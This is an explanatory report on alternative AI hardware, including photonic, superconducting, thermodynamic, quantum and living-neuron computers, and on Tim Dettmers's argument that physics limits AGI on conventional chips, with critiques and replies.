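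Photonics is closer to practical use for carrying data between chips than for calculation. Nvidia announced network switches with built-in optical connections in 2025 and claimed they use 3.5 times less power than conventional ones. Such links could make large clusters cheaper to run without changing how the chips calculate.

### Superconducting and thermodynamic chips

Some metals lose all electrical resistance near absolute zero, and engineers can use them to build very efficient switches called Josephson junctions. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites a 2019 adder from Nobuyuki Yoshikawa's group in Japan that released 24 kT of heat per junction. At 4.2 kelvin, that is about 1.4 × 10^-21 joules, or half the Landauer limit at room temperature.

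Refrigeration cancels that advantage. A perfect refrigerator would need about 70 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4.2 kelvin to room temperature, which raises the total to 24 kT at room temperature. Real refrigerators use several times more. Superconducting circuits could still use much less energy than today's chips, but they have far fewer components. In 2020 Yoshikawa's group built a 4-bit processor with about 20,000 junctions, while the H100 has 80 billion transistors.

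In September 2026, physicists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem described a superconducting memory bit that they estimate uses about five times as much energy as the Landauer limit. TechRadar's *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* points out that the estimate comes partly from simulations and that the university's claim of a million-fold advantage over ordinary computers does not account for refrigeration. One of the paper's three reviewers recommended against publishing it.

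Thermodynamic chips use the random fluctuations caused by heat instead of suppressing them. Many AI models need random numbers, for example to choose among likely answers. A circuit whose voltage fluctuates on its own can supply them using little energy. The start-up Extropic and researchers at MIT claim that this could make some AI calculations up to 10,000 times as efficient, but they have only simulated the design, according to IO+'s *New computer architecture aims to make AI more energy-efficient* (2026).

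Physical prototypes are tiny. In 2025 a team from Normal Computing, another start-up, reported that a circuit board with eight coupled cells could invert small matrices. Thermodynamic computers also trade off energy, speed and accuracy, as *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) discusses. A low energy figure therefore means little unless speed and accuracy are reported with it.

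### Quantum computers

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1. Measuring the qubits gives only one outcome, so a quantum algorithm has to make wrong answers cancel out and right answers reinforce each other. Researchers know how to do this for some problems, such as factoring large numbers and simulating molecules. In October 2025 Google reported that its Willow chip had run a physics calculation about 13,000 times as fast as a leading supercomputer could. Nobody has shown a comparable advantage in training large language models.

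The best quantum algorithm for searching N unsorted possibilities needs about √N steps instead of N. This gain is easily lost because quantum operations are slow. In 2023, Torsten Hoefler, Thomas Häner and Matthias Troyer considered a future machine with 10,000 error-corrected qubits and assumed that each operation takes 10 microseconds. An H100 can do 10^10 operations in that time. If checking a possibility takes one operation on either machine, the quantum computer is faster only when there are more than 10^20 possibilities, and a search that large takes over a day. If each check takes a thousand operations, the break-even search takes about three years.

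Loading data into a quantum computer is also slow. Hoefler and his colleagues assumed their machine could take in about a billion bits per second. GPT-3's weights fill 2.8 × 10^12 bits at 16 bits each, so loading them once would take about 47 minutes, compared with about a tenth of a second at the speed of an H100's memory. Even a large quantum computer would therefore be better suited to specialised calculations than to replacing AI chips.

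### How the candidates compare

The table shows gains in energy efficiency, except for quantum computers, where it shows gains in speed. The baselines also differ, so a larger number doesn't necessarily mean better hardware.

| Hardware | Claimed or projected gain | Measured result | Scale reached | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Up to 4,000× (Vaire's goal) | 1.4× on an adder (Vaire's own test) | One test chip with simple circuits | Proof of concept |
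| Neuromorphic | Up to 10× over small GPUs | About 2× over a small GPU (preliminary, with Intel co-authors); a quarter of an H100's efficiency on long prompts | 1,152 chips | Research systems |
| Analog in-memory | Up to 10,000× for attention (simulated) | 1.6× Rubin's 8-bit figure, for the analog chip only (IBM's own test) | 45 million weights on five chips | Research chips for large models |
| Photonic | Over 100× (Microsoft's projection) | 0.6× an H100 (Lightmatter's own test) | Six chips in one package | Optical links announced as products; processors are prototypes |
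| Superconducting | A million-fold without cooling (Hebrew University) | 24 kT per junction without cooling | 4-bit processor | Laboratory circuits |
| Thermodynamic | Up to 10,000× (simulated) | No measured gain on a large AI model | Eight cells on a circuit board | Early prototypes |
| Quantum | Very large, for certain problems | 13,000× on one physics calculation (Google's own test) | Over 1,000 qubits | Research machines |

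## Could living neurons do the computing?

A few companies and laboratories are growing neurons on chips and using the cells to process signals. These cultures have learned some very simple tasks, but the machines that keep the cells alive draw hundreds of thousands of times as much power as the cells should need.

### How a neuron-on-chip computer works

In March 2025, the Australian start-up Cortical Labs launched the CL1, a shoebox-sized computer that contains living human neurons and costs about $35,000. Its neurons start out as human blood cells, according to Tom's Hardware's *Human brain cells set to power two new data centers*. Technicians turn the blood cells into stem cells, which can develop into any type of tissue, and then into neurons.

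Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), of Cortical Labs and Honda, describe the rest of the process in *Embodied Neurocomputation*. They grew neurons for 30 to 40 days, placed about 200,000 of them on a chip with 60 electrodes, and gave them another 60 days to mature. The neurons form their own connections.

Software sends information to the culture as electrical pulses. It can represent a number by how fast the pulses come or by which electrodes deliver them. When neurons fire, nearby electrodes pick up small voltage changes called spikes, which a program counts. Zhou's team used this method to steer a character through a simulated grid towards food. They assigned three regions of the chip to moving forward, turning left and turning right, and the program chose the move whose region was most active compared with its usual level.

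An algorithm trains an artificial neural network by adjusting its weights directly. Researchers can't do that with a culture of neurons, so they send it feedback pulses and let the cells change their own connections. They send regular pulses after a good move and irregular ones after a bad move. The method comes from the free energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that living systems act to make their sensory input more predictable. If he is right, neurons should shift away from firing patterns that bring on irregular pulses.

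The cells also need life support. A CL1 has pumps, filters and a gas mixer, and keeps its culture warm in a nutrient liquid. Some units in the Zhou study still needed someone to change the liquid by hand every day. Cortical Labs says its machine can keep neurons alive for up to six months.

### Playing Pong

*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes DishBrain, a system in which cultures of neurons played a simplified version of Pong, a video game where the player moves a paddle to hit a ball. Some cultures used human neurons grown from stem cells, and others used neurons from mouse embryos.

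Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position to the cells. The choice of electrode showed where the ball was along one axis, and the pulse rate, from 4 to 40 a second, showed where it was along the other. Activity in some regions of the culture moved the paddle up, and activity in others moved it down. After a hit, all eight electrodes pulsed together 100 times a second for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the cells received four seconds of random pulses, and the ball set off again in a random direction.

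The team analysed 399 sessions, of which 138 used human cells and 101 used mouse cells. The other 160 were controls, in which the chip held liquid but no cells, the culture moved the paddle without information about the ball, or a computer moved the paddle at random. Each session lasted 20 minutes, and the researchers compared the average number of hits per rally in the first five minutes and the last fifteen. Only the cultures that received information about the ball improved, and they ended with more hits per rally than all the control groups.

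The controls make it unlikely that the electronics alone produced the effect. But the human cultures began by playing worse than the chips without cells, so part of their improvement came from making up that deficit. The paper is also inconsistent about rallies of more than three hits. According to the main text, the human cultures ended up with significantly more of these than the random computer player but not significantly more than the other controls, while according to a figure caption they beat all three.

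A second experiment, with 486 sessions over three days, tested the feedback. Cultures improved only when they got regular pulses for hits and random pulses for misses. They did not improve if the electrodes went silent after each hit or miss, or if the game carried on without feedback. Scores late in a session did not rise significantly from one day to the next, so there is little sign that the cultures built on what they had learned the day before.

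The word "sentience" in the title drew more criticism than the results. Kagan and his colleagues defined it as being responsive to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes, a definition that does not require feelings. In 2023 a group of neuroscientists led by Fuat Balcı argued in *Neuron*, which had published the study, that the experiments did not justify claims of sentience or intelligence.

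### Learning from fewer games

*Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025) compared 174 sessions with human cells and 110 with mouse cells against three deep reinforcement-learning algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO, which train an artificial neural network by trial and error. Five of the study's six authors worked for Cortical Labs.

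The researchers gave the cultures and the algorithms the same amount of practice. An average culture played 69 rallies in 20 minutes, so each algorithm got 70. The cultures averaged one rally every 17 seconds, including about eight seconds of feedback and rest after each miss, so they were not good players. The researchers also tried giving the algorithms more or less information about the game, but did not match the networks' size or power use. After the same number of rallies, the cultures did better than the algorithms on several measures of play.

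This result concerns sample efficiency, or how much a learner gains from each attempt, and does not show that the cultures have more computing power. An algorithm that learns less from each game can play more games, since a simulated game can run thousands of times faster than real time, while cells can't speed up.

Zhou and colleagues' best cultures scored 18 to 25% higher than a DQN after the same number of moves in the food-finding game, and the DQN needed at least four times as many episodes to catch up. But the DQN's network, with one input, only eight hidden units and three possible moves, needs about 64 FLOP to choose a move. Even if training multiplied that by 10,000, then 1,000 episodes of 30 moves would take about 2 × 10^10 FLOP. A laptop can do that in under a second, while five episodes with a culture took roughly half an hour.

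The cultures probably did learn something. With the best settings, they chose the right move 39% of the time in the first episode and 53% in the fifth, while guessing would give 33%. The improvement disappeared when the researchers removed the cells or scrambled which region controlled which move. But these were the best results from a search through 1,296 combinations of pulse settings, and with the worst settings, the cultures did worse than chance and declined further.

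### Digits, organoids and Doom

Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues at Dresden University of Technology rented a CL1 over the internet and tried to teach it to tell handwritten digits apart (*Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks*, 2026). They shrank each image to 4 by 4 pixels and assigned one electrode to each pixel. In the best of 55 sessions with their most successful method, the system distinguished 0 from 1 with 95.6% accuracy. With four digits, accuracy fell to 50.6%, compared with 25% for guessing.

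The feedback contributed little even in the best session. A conventional program had already learned to read the culture's responses with 91.9% accuracy before the feedback began. With every other method the team tried, accuracy fell once feedback started. The results also come from a single culture. In later sessions, its activity became concentrated in one part of the chip, and accuracy dropped.

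Training only the program that reads the cells is called reservoir computing. The living network mixes its inputs in complicated ways and briefly retains traces of earlier ones, so a simple program can find useful patterns in its activity. In 2023 Hongwei Cai and colleagues at Indiana University used this method with a brain organoid, a small three-dimensional clump of neurons. Their system learned to identify which of eight speakers was pronouncing Japanese vowels in a recording. It was right about 78% of the time, and ordinary software does much better.

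Sasitharan Balasubramaniam's laboratory at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln used the same method to make a CL1 play Mario Kart, a racing game. It cut training time from several days to a few minutes, according to Yeni Akit's *Bilim insanları peşine düştü... İnsanların yerini yapay zeka alacak! Beyin hücreleri*, a Turkish news report. The laboratory also says that a culture remembered the game after learning other tasks, but has not yet published that result.

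FinalSpark, a Swiss company, rents out organoids for $500 a month. Each is half a millimetre wide and has eight electrodes, according to Scientific American's *These Living Computers Are Made from Human Neurons*. Users can train them with electrical pulses or with dopamine and serotonin, two chemicals that neurons use to signal each other. FinalSpark's goal is AI that uses 100,000 times less energy than it takes to train today's best models.

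The most widely publicised demonstration came in early 2026, when a CL1 played the shooting game Doom. Software turned events on the screen into patterns of pulses and turned the neurons' resulting spikes into moves and shots. Particle.news' *Cortical Labs Shows Human Neuron Computer Playing Doom, Invites Developers* reports that the cells played like a novice. A video can't show how much of that play was due to the neurons, because ordinary software handled both their input and their output. Measuring the neurons' contribution would take controls like those in the Pong experiments, with the same software connected to a chip without cells.

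### The biological data centres of 2026

Cortical Labs has since put CL1s into racks, which it calls a biological data centre. Its Melbourne site has 120 units that customers can use remotely. On 6 August 2026 the company showed a rack of 20 units at the National University of Singapore, where the medical school is growing the cells (NUS Medicine, 2026). DayOne, a data-centre operator that helps fund the project, says it could expand to 1,000 units if tests succeed and regulators agree. Bloomberg's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) describes the technology as "years or decades away" from challenging mainstream chips.

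Reports disagree about how many neurons a unit contains. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) says the Singapore rack has 16 million, or 800,000 per unit, and the Dresden team also gives 800,000 for its CL1. But Cortical Labs' own researchers put 200,000 on each chip. The company's chief executive, Hon Weng Chong, told Frazis in *Living computers* that about 200,000 is typical and 800,000 is possible. The 800,000 figure probably spread from coverage of DishBrain, since *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) gives it for the Pong cultures. At the typical count, the Singapore rack would have about 4 million neurons. The university's announcement gives no number.

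Power use is less disputed. Cortical Labs says each unit uses about 25 watts (Stan, 2026, *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating*). Zhou's team measured 67 units for two days and found a median of 22.7 watts. Chong has also said that the system uses less energy than a handheld calculator, but that could be true only of the cells. The brain's 20 watts, divided among 86 billion neurons, is about 2.3 × 10^-10 watts each, so 200,000 neurons would need about 50 microwatts. At 25 watts, the whole unit uses about 500,000 times as much.

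Nobody has published a measure of how much useful work a CL1 does per joule. Zhou and colleagues argue that FLOP are the wrong unit for living neurons, but researchers could still compare energy use per finished task.

The Dresden experiment allows a rough comparison. Showing the culture 1,000 images took about three hours, or 11 seconds per image. At 22.7 watts, that is about 245 joules per image. An H100 could perform over 3 × 10^14 FLOP with that energy, while a single artificial neuron with 16 weights could separate the same 0s and 1s using about 32 FLOP per image. The Dresden team was comparing types of pulses, not trying to save time or energy, so a better design could use much less of both. But efficiency would have to improve enormously for the culture to compete with a chip on this task.

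### Scaling up to a brain

The table shows what it would take to assemble as many neurons as a human brain has out of today's CL1s.

| | 200,000 neurons per unit | 800,000 neurons per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Units for 86 billion neurons | 430,000 | 107,500 |
| Power at 25 W per unit | 10.8 MW | 2.7 MW |
| Compared with a brain's 20 W | 540,000 times | 130,000 times |
| Price at $35,000 per unit | $15 billion | $3.8 billion |
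| Cultures to replace each day, if they last six months | about 2,400 | about 590 |

At the typical count, the machines would draw about as much power as 15,000 H100s. Carlsmith's middle estimate of the brain's speed corresponds to one H100, and his high estimate to 100. The cells are very efficient, but their support equipment uses far more energy than the cells save.

The CL1 is a laboratory instrument, and a purpose-built factory wouldn't need 430,000 separate sets of pumps and heaters. Power per neuron could fall a long way if many cultures shared their life support. But the average unit, including the electronics that send and read the signals, would have to run on 1.6 milliwatts to match the 700 watts of one H100, or 160 milliwatts to match the hundred H100s of the high estimate.

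Even then, 86 billion neurons in dishes would not amount to a brain. Evolution and experience have shaped how a brain's neurons connect, sometimes across long distances. Neurons in separate CL1s could exchange signals only through 60 electrodes per unit. Neuron counts are a poor guide to ability in animals too. An African elephant, for example, has about three times as many neurons as a person. iDNES.cz's *Firma staví datacentra z živých lidských mozkových buněk*, a Czech news report, compares a CL1 with a small mining bee, which has about 234,000 neurons. The bee can fly, find flowers and return to its nest, but the Dresden culture struggled to tell four digits apart.

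### Obstacles and replies

In February 2023 Lena Smirnova, Thomas Hartung and colleagues set out a research programme called organoid intelligence. They wanted to enlarge organoids from fewer than 100,000 cells to about 10 million, though the brain has about 8,600 times that many neurons. They also proposed ways around some of the main obstacles, including oxygen supply.

A culture has no blood vessels, so oxygen has to diffuse in from the surface while the cells use it up. For a sphere of tissue, the largest radius at which oxygen still reaches the centre is

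radius = √(6 × D × C ÷ M)

where D is the speed at which oxygen diffuses (about 2 × 10^-9 square metres per second), C is its concentration at the surface (about 0.2 moles per cubic metre) and M is the rate at which the tissue consumes it (about 0.027 moles per cubic metre per second in an adult brain). The radius comes to 0.3 millimetres, so the sphere can be about 0.6 millimetres wide. FinalSpark's organoids are just under that size. Young tissue uses less oxygen and can grow somewhat larger, but the cells in the middle of big organoids often die.

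If a half-millimetre organoid holds 100,000 cells, one with 10 million would be about 2.3 millimetres wide. Smirnova and her colleagues suggested running tiny channels through the tissue to carry oxygen and nutrients, as blood vessels do. Flat cultures like those in the CL1 don't need such channels, but they take up a lot of space and can't form a brain's three-dimensional wiring.

Electrodes limit how much information can get in and out. In a typical CL1, each electrode serves over 3,000 neurons. If each of the 60 electrodes could send either a pulse or no pulse 100 times a second, together they would carry 6,000 bits per second, compared with almost 3 × 10^13 for an H100's memory. DishBrain used a denser chip that recorded from 1,024 channels. For organoids, the 2023 programme proposed flexible shells of electrodes that wrap around the tissue. These would record from the whole surface,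 but cells deep inside would still be hard to reach.

Neuron cultures also die. Cortical Labs says its cultures live for up to six months, and its researchers spend about three months preparing each one. Stanford researchers have kept human brain organoids alive for almost two years, but survival doesn't guarantee that the cells keep working well or remember their training.

A trained culture can't be copied, which may be its most serious commercial disadvantage. A company that has trained a language model can copy its weights to thousands of chips and spread the cost of training over all of them. Nobody can measure the strength of every synapse in a living culture or reproduce those strengths in another, so each culture has to learn its task separately, and what it learned is lost when it dies. But Zhou and colleagues found that pulse settings that worked well for some cultures also worked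 for others, so a company could reuse its training method.

Larger cultures might also have interests of their own. A flat layer of 200,000 neurons has no body and fewer neurons than a honeybee, and few researchers think it can suffer. That possibility would be harder to dismiss for a large, well-organised piece of human brain tissue that learns from experience, and scientists have no agreed test for consciousness in such tissue. The more the tissue could do, the more reason there would be to ask whether running it or switching it off harms it.

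The 2023 programme's answer was to have ethicists work alongside the scientists from the start and to involve the public. It also raised the question of what donors should be able to decide about tissue grown from their cells. In *Harnessing Intelligence from Brain Cells In Vitro*, Kagan, Habibollahi and colleagues argue that stem cells allow "ethical scalability" because researchers can grow neurons without taking them from brains. This argument doesn't address what a large culture might experience.

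Many people in the field now make more modest claims than the ones their critics attack. Chong told NUS Medicine that biological computing supplements AI where data is scarce, and he named drug discovery and robotics as possible uses. A living culture has an advantage over a chip for testing drugs on human neurons, and it doesn't need to be fast or cheap per calculation to do that. Those uses would not add much to the computing power available for AGI.

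### Computing with DNA

DNA computers use biological molecules but no living cells. In 1994 Leonard Adleman used DNA to find a route that visited each of seven points exactly once. He encoded the points and the links between them as short strands, let them join into every possible route at the same time, and chemically filtered out the wrong ones. The reactions used very little energy, but the laboratory work took about a week. The method also needs a separate strand for every candidate answer, and Juris Hartmanis calculated in 1995 that 200 points would require DNA weighing more than the Earth. Later designs avoid listing every answer. In 2018 Kevin Cherry and Lulu Qian at Caltech built a small neural network from DNA that recognised handwritten digits, but each answer took hours. DNA may be more useful for storing data or making simple decisions inside the body than for running AI models.

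## Does physics rule out AGI on conventional computers?

If living neurons and new kinds of hardware can't soon replace GPUs, AGI will have to run on conventional chips. Tim Dettmers, of Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, argues that AGI can't run on them. He has spent much of his career making AI models run on less hardware. His first version of the argument started from the density of the brain, and a later one from the resources needed to move data.

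### The argument of 2020

In August 2020, users of the forum LessWrong posted their forecasts in *Forecasting Thread* (2020). Weighted by votes, they had a median date for AGI of June 2047. Dettmers posted a very different forecast, with a peak between 2035 and 2037 and no chance afterwards. He reasoned as follows:

1. Intelligence depends on computing power, and the brain packs computation far more densely than any classical computer ever will, on about 20 watts.
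2. Silicon can't reach that density. Transistors can't be smaller than atoms, a given area of chip can shed only so much heat, and larger on-chip memories are slower. Chips would hit these limits within a couple of years, after improving by about two orders of magnitude.
3. More chips can't make up the difference, because communication between them takes time. Beyond some size, a larger cluster is slower. Neural networks that scale better would add only one or two orders of magnitude.
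4. Nobody can build a brain from living tissue, because that would require understanding it at the level of proteins.
5. Only quantum computers remain, and they might overtake classical ones around 2035. If they don't work, AGI never comes.

The second and third steps together allow 1,000- to 10,000-fold growth. Dettmers didn't say exactly what would grow, but training compute is a reasonable test. Grok 4's training in 2025 took about 1,600 times as much computation as GPT-3's in 2020. Growth over those five years therefore exceeded the low end of his range, partly because developers spent more and trained for longer.

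Dettmers also expected models not to improve much further, and that was wrong. In January 2026 he published a guide to automating work with AI agents. He uses the agents to write code and help draft assessments of scientific papers.

### Does AGI need 10^21 FLOP/s?

The claim about density relies on an estimate of how much computing a brain does. Dettmers (2015), in *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I*, compared a neuron to a convolutional network, a type of neural network that applies small filters across an image. He multiplied:

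86 billion neurons × 200 updates per second × (10,000 synapses × 5 time steps) × (250 dendritic branches × 5 time steps) = 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s

That is about a million times Carlsmith's middle estimate. Dettmers called it a lower bound, because it leaves out learning, gene regulation and several other processes in the cell.

The physicist Steven Byrnes criticized the formula in *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"* (2021). His main objection is that it pairs every synapse with every branch of the neuron, although each synapse sits on only one branch. A program could process each synapse once and then combine the results branch by branch. The formula would then add 10,000 and 250 instead of multiplying them to get 2.5 million, which would reduce the computation more than 200-fold.

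The formula also pairs each of five recent moments at the synapse with each of five at the branch, which multiplies the work by 25. Byrnes would instead have the program keep a running record of the neuron's state and update it. Most synapses are also silent at any given moment, so skipping them saves roughly another factor of ten. With all these changes, he got a figure about 50,000 times lower. That would be 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, well within Carlsmith's range. Byrnes offered the lower figure only as a criticism of the formula, not as his own estimate of the brain. In December 2025 he added that he was more confident in this criticism than ever.

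Even if the formula were right, it would not show that AGI is impossible, as a commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out. The computing needed to simulate a brain is enough for human-level intelligence, so it is an upper bound on what AGI needs. Ruling out AGI requires a lower bound, and nobody has a useful one.

Dettmers had already answered a similar objection in 2015. He argued that because brains use so much food, evolution must have optimised them heavily, so it is naive to expect engineers to do the same work with much less computation. But brains also had to run on 20 watts and fit through a birth canal, and a design that is excellent under those constraints may not be the one that takes the fewest FLOP. Dettmers accepted that a machine doesn't have to copy every detail of the brain and asked which details it could leave out, which is still an open question.

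Conventional hardware has since come close to even his figure. The Colossus 2 data centre has a peak speed of about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. Dettmers would object to using peak speed. He preferred a test that involves a lot of communication, and the fastest supercomputer of 2013 scored less than 2% as high on it as on the standard test. If a brain-like program used 20% of peak speed, Colossus 2 would deliver almost a third of his requirement. Meeting it in full would take about 1.3 million of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, which would draw around 3.4 gigawatts in a data centre of Nvidia's design. Building this would be extraordinarily expensive, but no law of physics forbids it.

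### Does computing have to be dense?

A data centre can get around the heat limit by spreading its chips out, as long as the extra distance doesn't slow it down too much. One participant in the *Forecasting Thread* pointed out that a signal takes about 5 milliseconds to get from one neuron to the next. Light travels 1,500 kilometres in that time, so a computer 1,500 kilometres across could pass signals between its artificial neurons about as quickly as a brain does. In a data centre one kilometre across, light in an optical fibre gets from one end to the other in about 5 microseconds, a thousandth of the neuron's delay.

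The bigger difficulty is the amount of data that chips have to exchange. In the simplest way of training a model on many chips, each chip has a copy of the model and works on its own share of a batch of examples. The chips then combine their corrections to the weights before starting the next batch:

time per step = (total arithmetic ÷ number of chips) + communication

With common methods, each chip sends about the same amount of data no matter how many chips there are. The table uses invented figures of 10,000 chip-seconds of arithmetic and 0.2 seconds of communication per step.

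| Chips | Arithmetic (s) | Communication (s) | Whole step (s) | Share of time on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.2 | 10.2 | 98% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 83% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 33% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.21 | 5% |

Going from 10,000 chips to 100,000 makes training only four times as fast, and the next tenfold increase makes it just 43% faster. Real systems do better by sending data while they calculate, so communication adds no delay as long as it takes less time than the arithmetic. But if communication time grows with the number of chips, adding chips eventually slows training down. Dettmers reported that doubling the number of GPUs sometimes doubled the training time.

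Developers can raise the limit by using larger batches, which give each chip more work between exchanges. With a batch ten times as large, 100,000 chips in the example would again spend 83% of their time on arithmetic. Larger batches stop helping once extra examples barely change the average correction. OpenAI researchers found in 2018 that harder tasks can use larger batches, so the limit has moved up as models have improved.

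Mixture-of-experts models, which Dettmers expected to help, divide a network into many parts and use only a few of them for each token. The number of parameters can then grow much faster than the amount of arithmetic. DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model from 2026, uses this design and has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*. The design creates extra traffic because each token's data must travel to the chips that hold the parts it needs.

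So Dettmers is right that any given network technology limits how large a cluster is worth building, but that limit has risen. Microsoft's 2020 supercomputer for OpenAI had 10,000 GPUs, while the largest AI systems of 2025 had more than 100,000 much faster ones. Denser packaging and optical links could raise the limit again.

Some engineers now doubt that such large machines are necessary. Lockwood (2026) makes that claim in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*. He helped design Microsoft's training clusters but has since moved to the data-storage company VAST. If he is right, limits on cluster size matter less than Dettmers thought.

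### The cost of moving data

In December 2025 Dettmers published *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, a new version of his argument that doesn't rely on an estimate of the brain's computing speed. He writes that useful computation consists of bringing distant information together and then transforming it. Smaller transistors make transforming information more efficient but help much less with moving it, so arithmetic improves faster than the memory that supplies its data.

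A longer wire has more resistance and capacitance, and its delay depends on the product of the two, so doubling the length of a plain wire quadruples the delay. Chip designers break up long wires with amplifiers, which makes the delay roughly proportional to length but uses extra energy and space. Dettmers's statement that the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance is therefore too strong for a well-designed chip.

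Signals also have to travel farther in larger memories. On a flat chip, a memory with 100 times the capacity is about ten times as wide. Processors therefore keep a small, fast memory next to each arithmetic unit and larger, slower ones farther away. Fetching data from separate memory chips takes even more time and energy than fetching it from memory on the processor. The engineer Mark Horowitz estimated in 2014 that fetching a 32-bit number from separate chips took over a hundred times as much energy as multiplying it.

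When an H100 runs a language model for one user, its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. Its memory delivers about 3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second, so to stay fully busy on 16-bit numbers, the chip has to do about 300 FLOP for every byte it fetches. To write one token, it fetches each two-byte weight and does two FLOP with it, or one FLOP per byte. Serving 300 users at once would in principle keep the arithmetic units busy, because the chip would use each fetched weight for all 300. But it also has to fetch separate data about each user's conversation, which it can't reuse for other users.

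Rubin's specifications partly support Dettmers. Nvidia lists a memory speed of 22 × 10^12 bytes per second, so Rubin needs only about 180 FLOP per byte on 16-bit numbers. But on 8-bit numbers, the requirement has risen from about 600 to 800 FLOP per byte. Memory speed has kept up with the gains from better transistors, but not with the added gains from using shorter numbers.

### Why numbers can't keep getting shorter

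A number with b bits can take at most 2^b values, which is 65,536 for 16 bits, 256 for 8 bits and 16 for 4 bits. In the usual 4-bit format, the positive values are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, so a weight of 2.4 is rounded to 2, an error of 17%. Models still work despite such errors because each output is a sum of thousands of products, and many of the errors cancel out.

Chips also group the numbers into blocks, each with its own scale factor, so that the few available values cover the range the block needs. If 16 four-bit numbers share an 8-bit scale factor, each takes up 4.5 bits in total. Smaller blocks fit the numbers better but need more scale factors. Dettmers concludes that designers can now only trade memory against speed. In experiments published in 2022, he and Luke Zettlemoyer found that, for the same memory, a model with more 4-bit weights usually beats one with fewer 8-bit weights.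 At 3 bits, the loss of accuracy outweighed the gain from having more weights.

Some designs use fewer than 4 bits, such as the Loihi 2 model, whose weights can take only three values. But if speed keeps doubling each time the number of bits halves, even a 1-bit format would be only about four times as fast as a 4-bit one.

Developers can still gain some speed from today's number formats. Rubin does almost nine times as many FLOP per second on 4-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a developer who trains in 16 bits could train much faster if training worked at 4 bits. Less remains to be gained in running finished models, because some already use smaller formats. DeepSeek V4, for example, comes with a mixture of 4-bit and 8-bit weights, according to SemiAnalysis. Dettmers is probably right that this source of growth is nearly exhausted.

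### Have GPUs stopped improving?

Dettmers goes further and claims that GPUs reached their best performance per dollar around 2018. In his view, all later gains have come from features that can be added only once, such as matrix units, high-bandwidth memory and shorter numbers. But Epoch AI's measure of price-performance excludes gains from shorter numbers, and it still roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. His claim fits energy efficiency better, since Rubin does only about a fifth more 16-bit FLOP per joule than the H100.

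One-off features are also hard to distinguish from real progress. FinFETs were a one-off feature too, as was putting several processors on one chip. The forecasts point to slower growth rather than none. Dettmers himself expects further gains from better memory and from joining chips in one package. He thinks improvements to whole racks of chips will run out in 2026 or 2027, and TSMC's roadmap has small gains continuing until at least 2029.

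He also claims that only one or two years of scaling remain. He argues that steady progress takes exponentially more computing. While GPUs were improving exponentially, developers could get that computing at a roughly steady cost, but now their costs have to grow exponentially.

Spending on chips was already rising exponentially, and it contributed more to the growth of training runs than better price-performance did. Dettmers is right that spending can't keep rising this way forever, but that limit is financial, and he doesn't show how he arrives at his estimate of one or two years.

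Developers haven't published enough about the largest training runs of 2026 to test the claim directly, but data-centre construction shows no sign of being about to stop. SemiAnalysis (2026), a research firm that tracks chips and data centres, reports 60 gigawatts of data centres under construction and expects 50 more gigawatts in 2027. Nvidia's figure is 40,000 Rubin chips per 100 megawatts, so 50 gigawatts could power 20 million of them. Those chips would have about five times the 16-bit computing power of all the AI chips running at the end of 2025, though some of the capacity will go to other chips and other work.

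### Dan Fu's reply

A week after Dettmers's essay, Dan Fu published a reply, "Yes, AGI Can Happen". Fu is a professor at the University of California, San Diego, and leads work on kernels, the low-level programs that run on GPUs, at the cloud company Together AI. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he argues that leading training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 used only about 20% of their chips' peak speed, and that the figure is often in single digits when companies run finished models. He expects better software and 4-bit training to bring the next tenfold gain.

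Meta trained its largest Llama 4 model with 8-bit numbers and reported about 3.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s per GPU. That is 20% of an H100's 8-bit peak but 39% of its 16-bit peak, so utilisation looks low partly because the chip's peak is higher for shorter numbers.

Low utilisation also follows from Dettmers's argument about data movement. If chips are waiting for memory or for each other, software can recover only some of the lost time. Raising utilisation from 20% to 50% would make training 2.5 times as fast, which equals about seven months of growth at the recent rate of fivefold a year. Switching from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers would at best double the speed again. Fu responds well to the claim that progress is about to stop, but these gains are also limited.

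Software has had larger effects on finished models. In 2026, engineers raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's output on AMD's MI355X chips from 20 to 2,256 tokens per second per GPU within 26 days, according to SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization*. Much of this roughly 110-fold gain reflects how slow the first version was, since it had only just started working, so another gain of that size on the same chip is unlikely.

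Fu also argues that models lag behind the hardware. New chips take months to install, and training on them takes months more, so today's models were trained on older chips. Even if GPUs stopped improving now, developers would still have the latest generation to train on. A cluster of Rubins has four times the 16-bit speed of the same number of H100s. This lag delays any plateau by a few years, but we can't infer from it where the plateau would be.

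### Tissue, quantum computers and consciousness

Dettmers confuses designing tissue with growing it when he claims that building a brain from living tissue requires protein-level understanding. Cortical Labs already grows working neurons without knowing what each protein does, though making tissue with a particular ability would take much more control over how it develops. Problems with oxygen supply, electrodes and copying may well still keep living hardware impractical.

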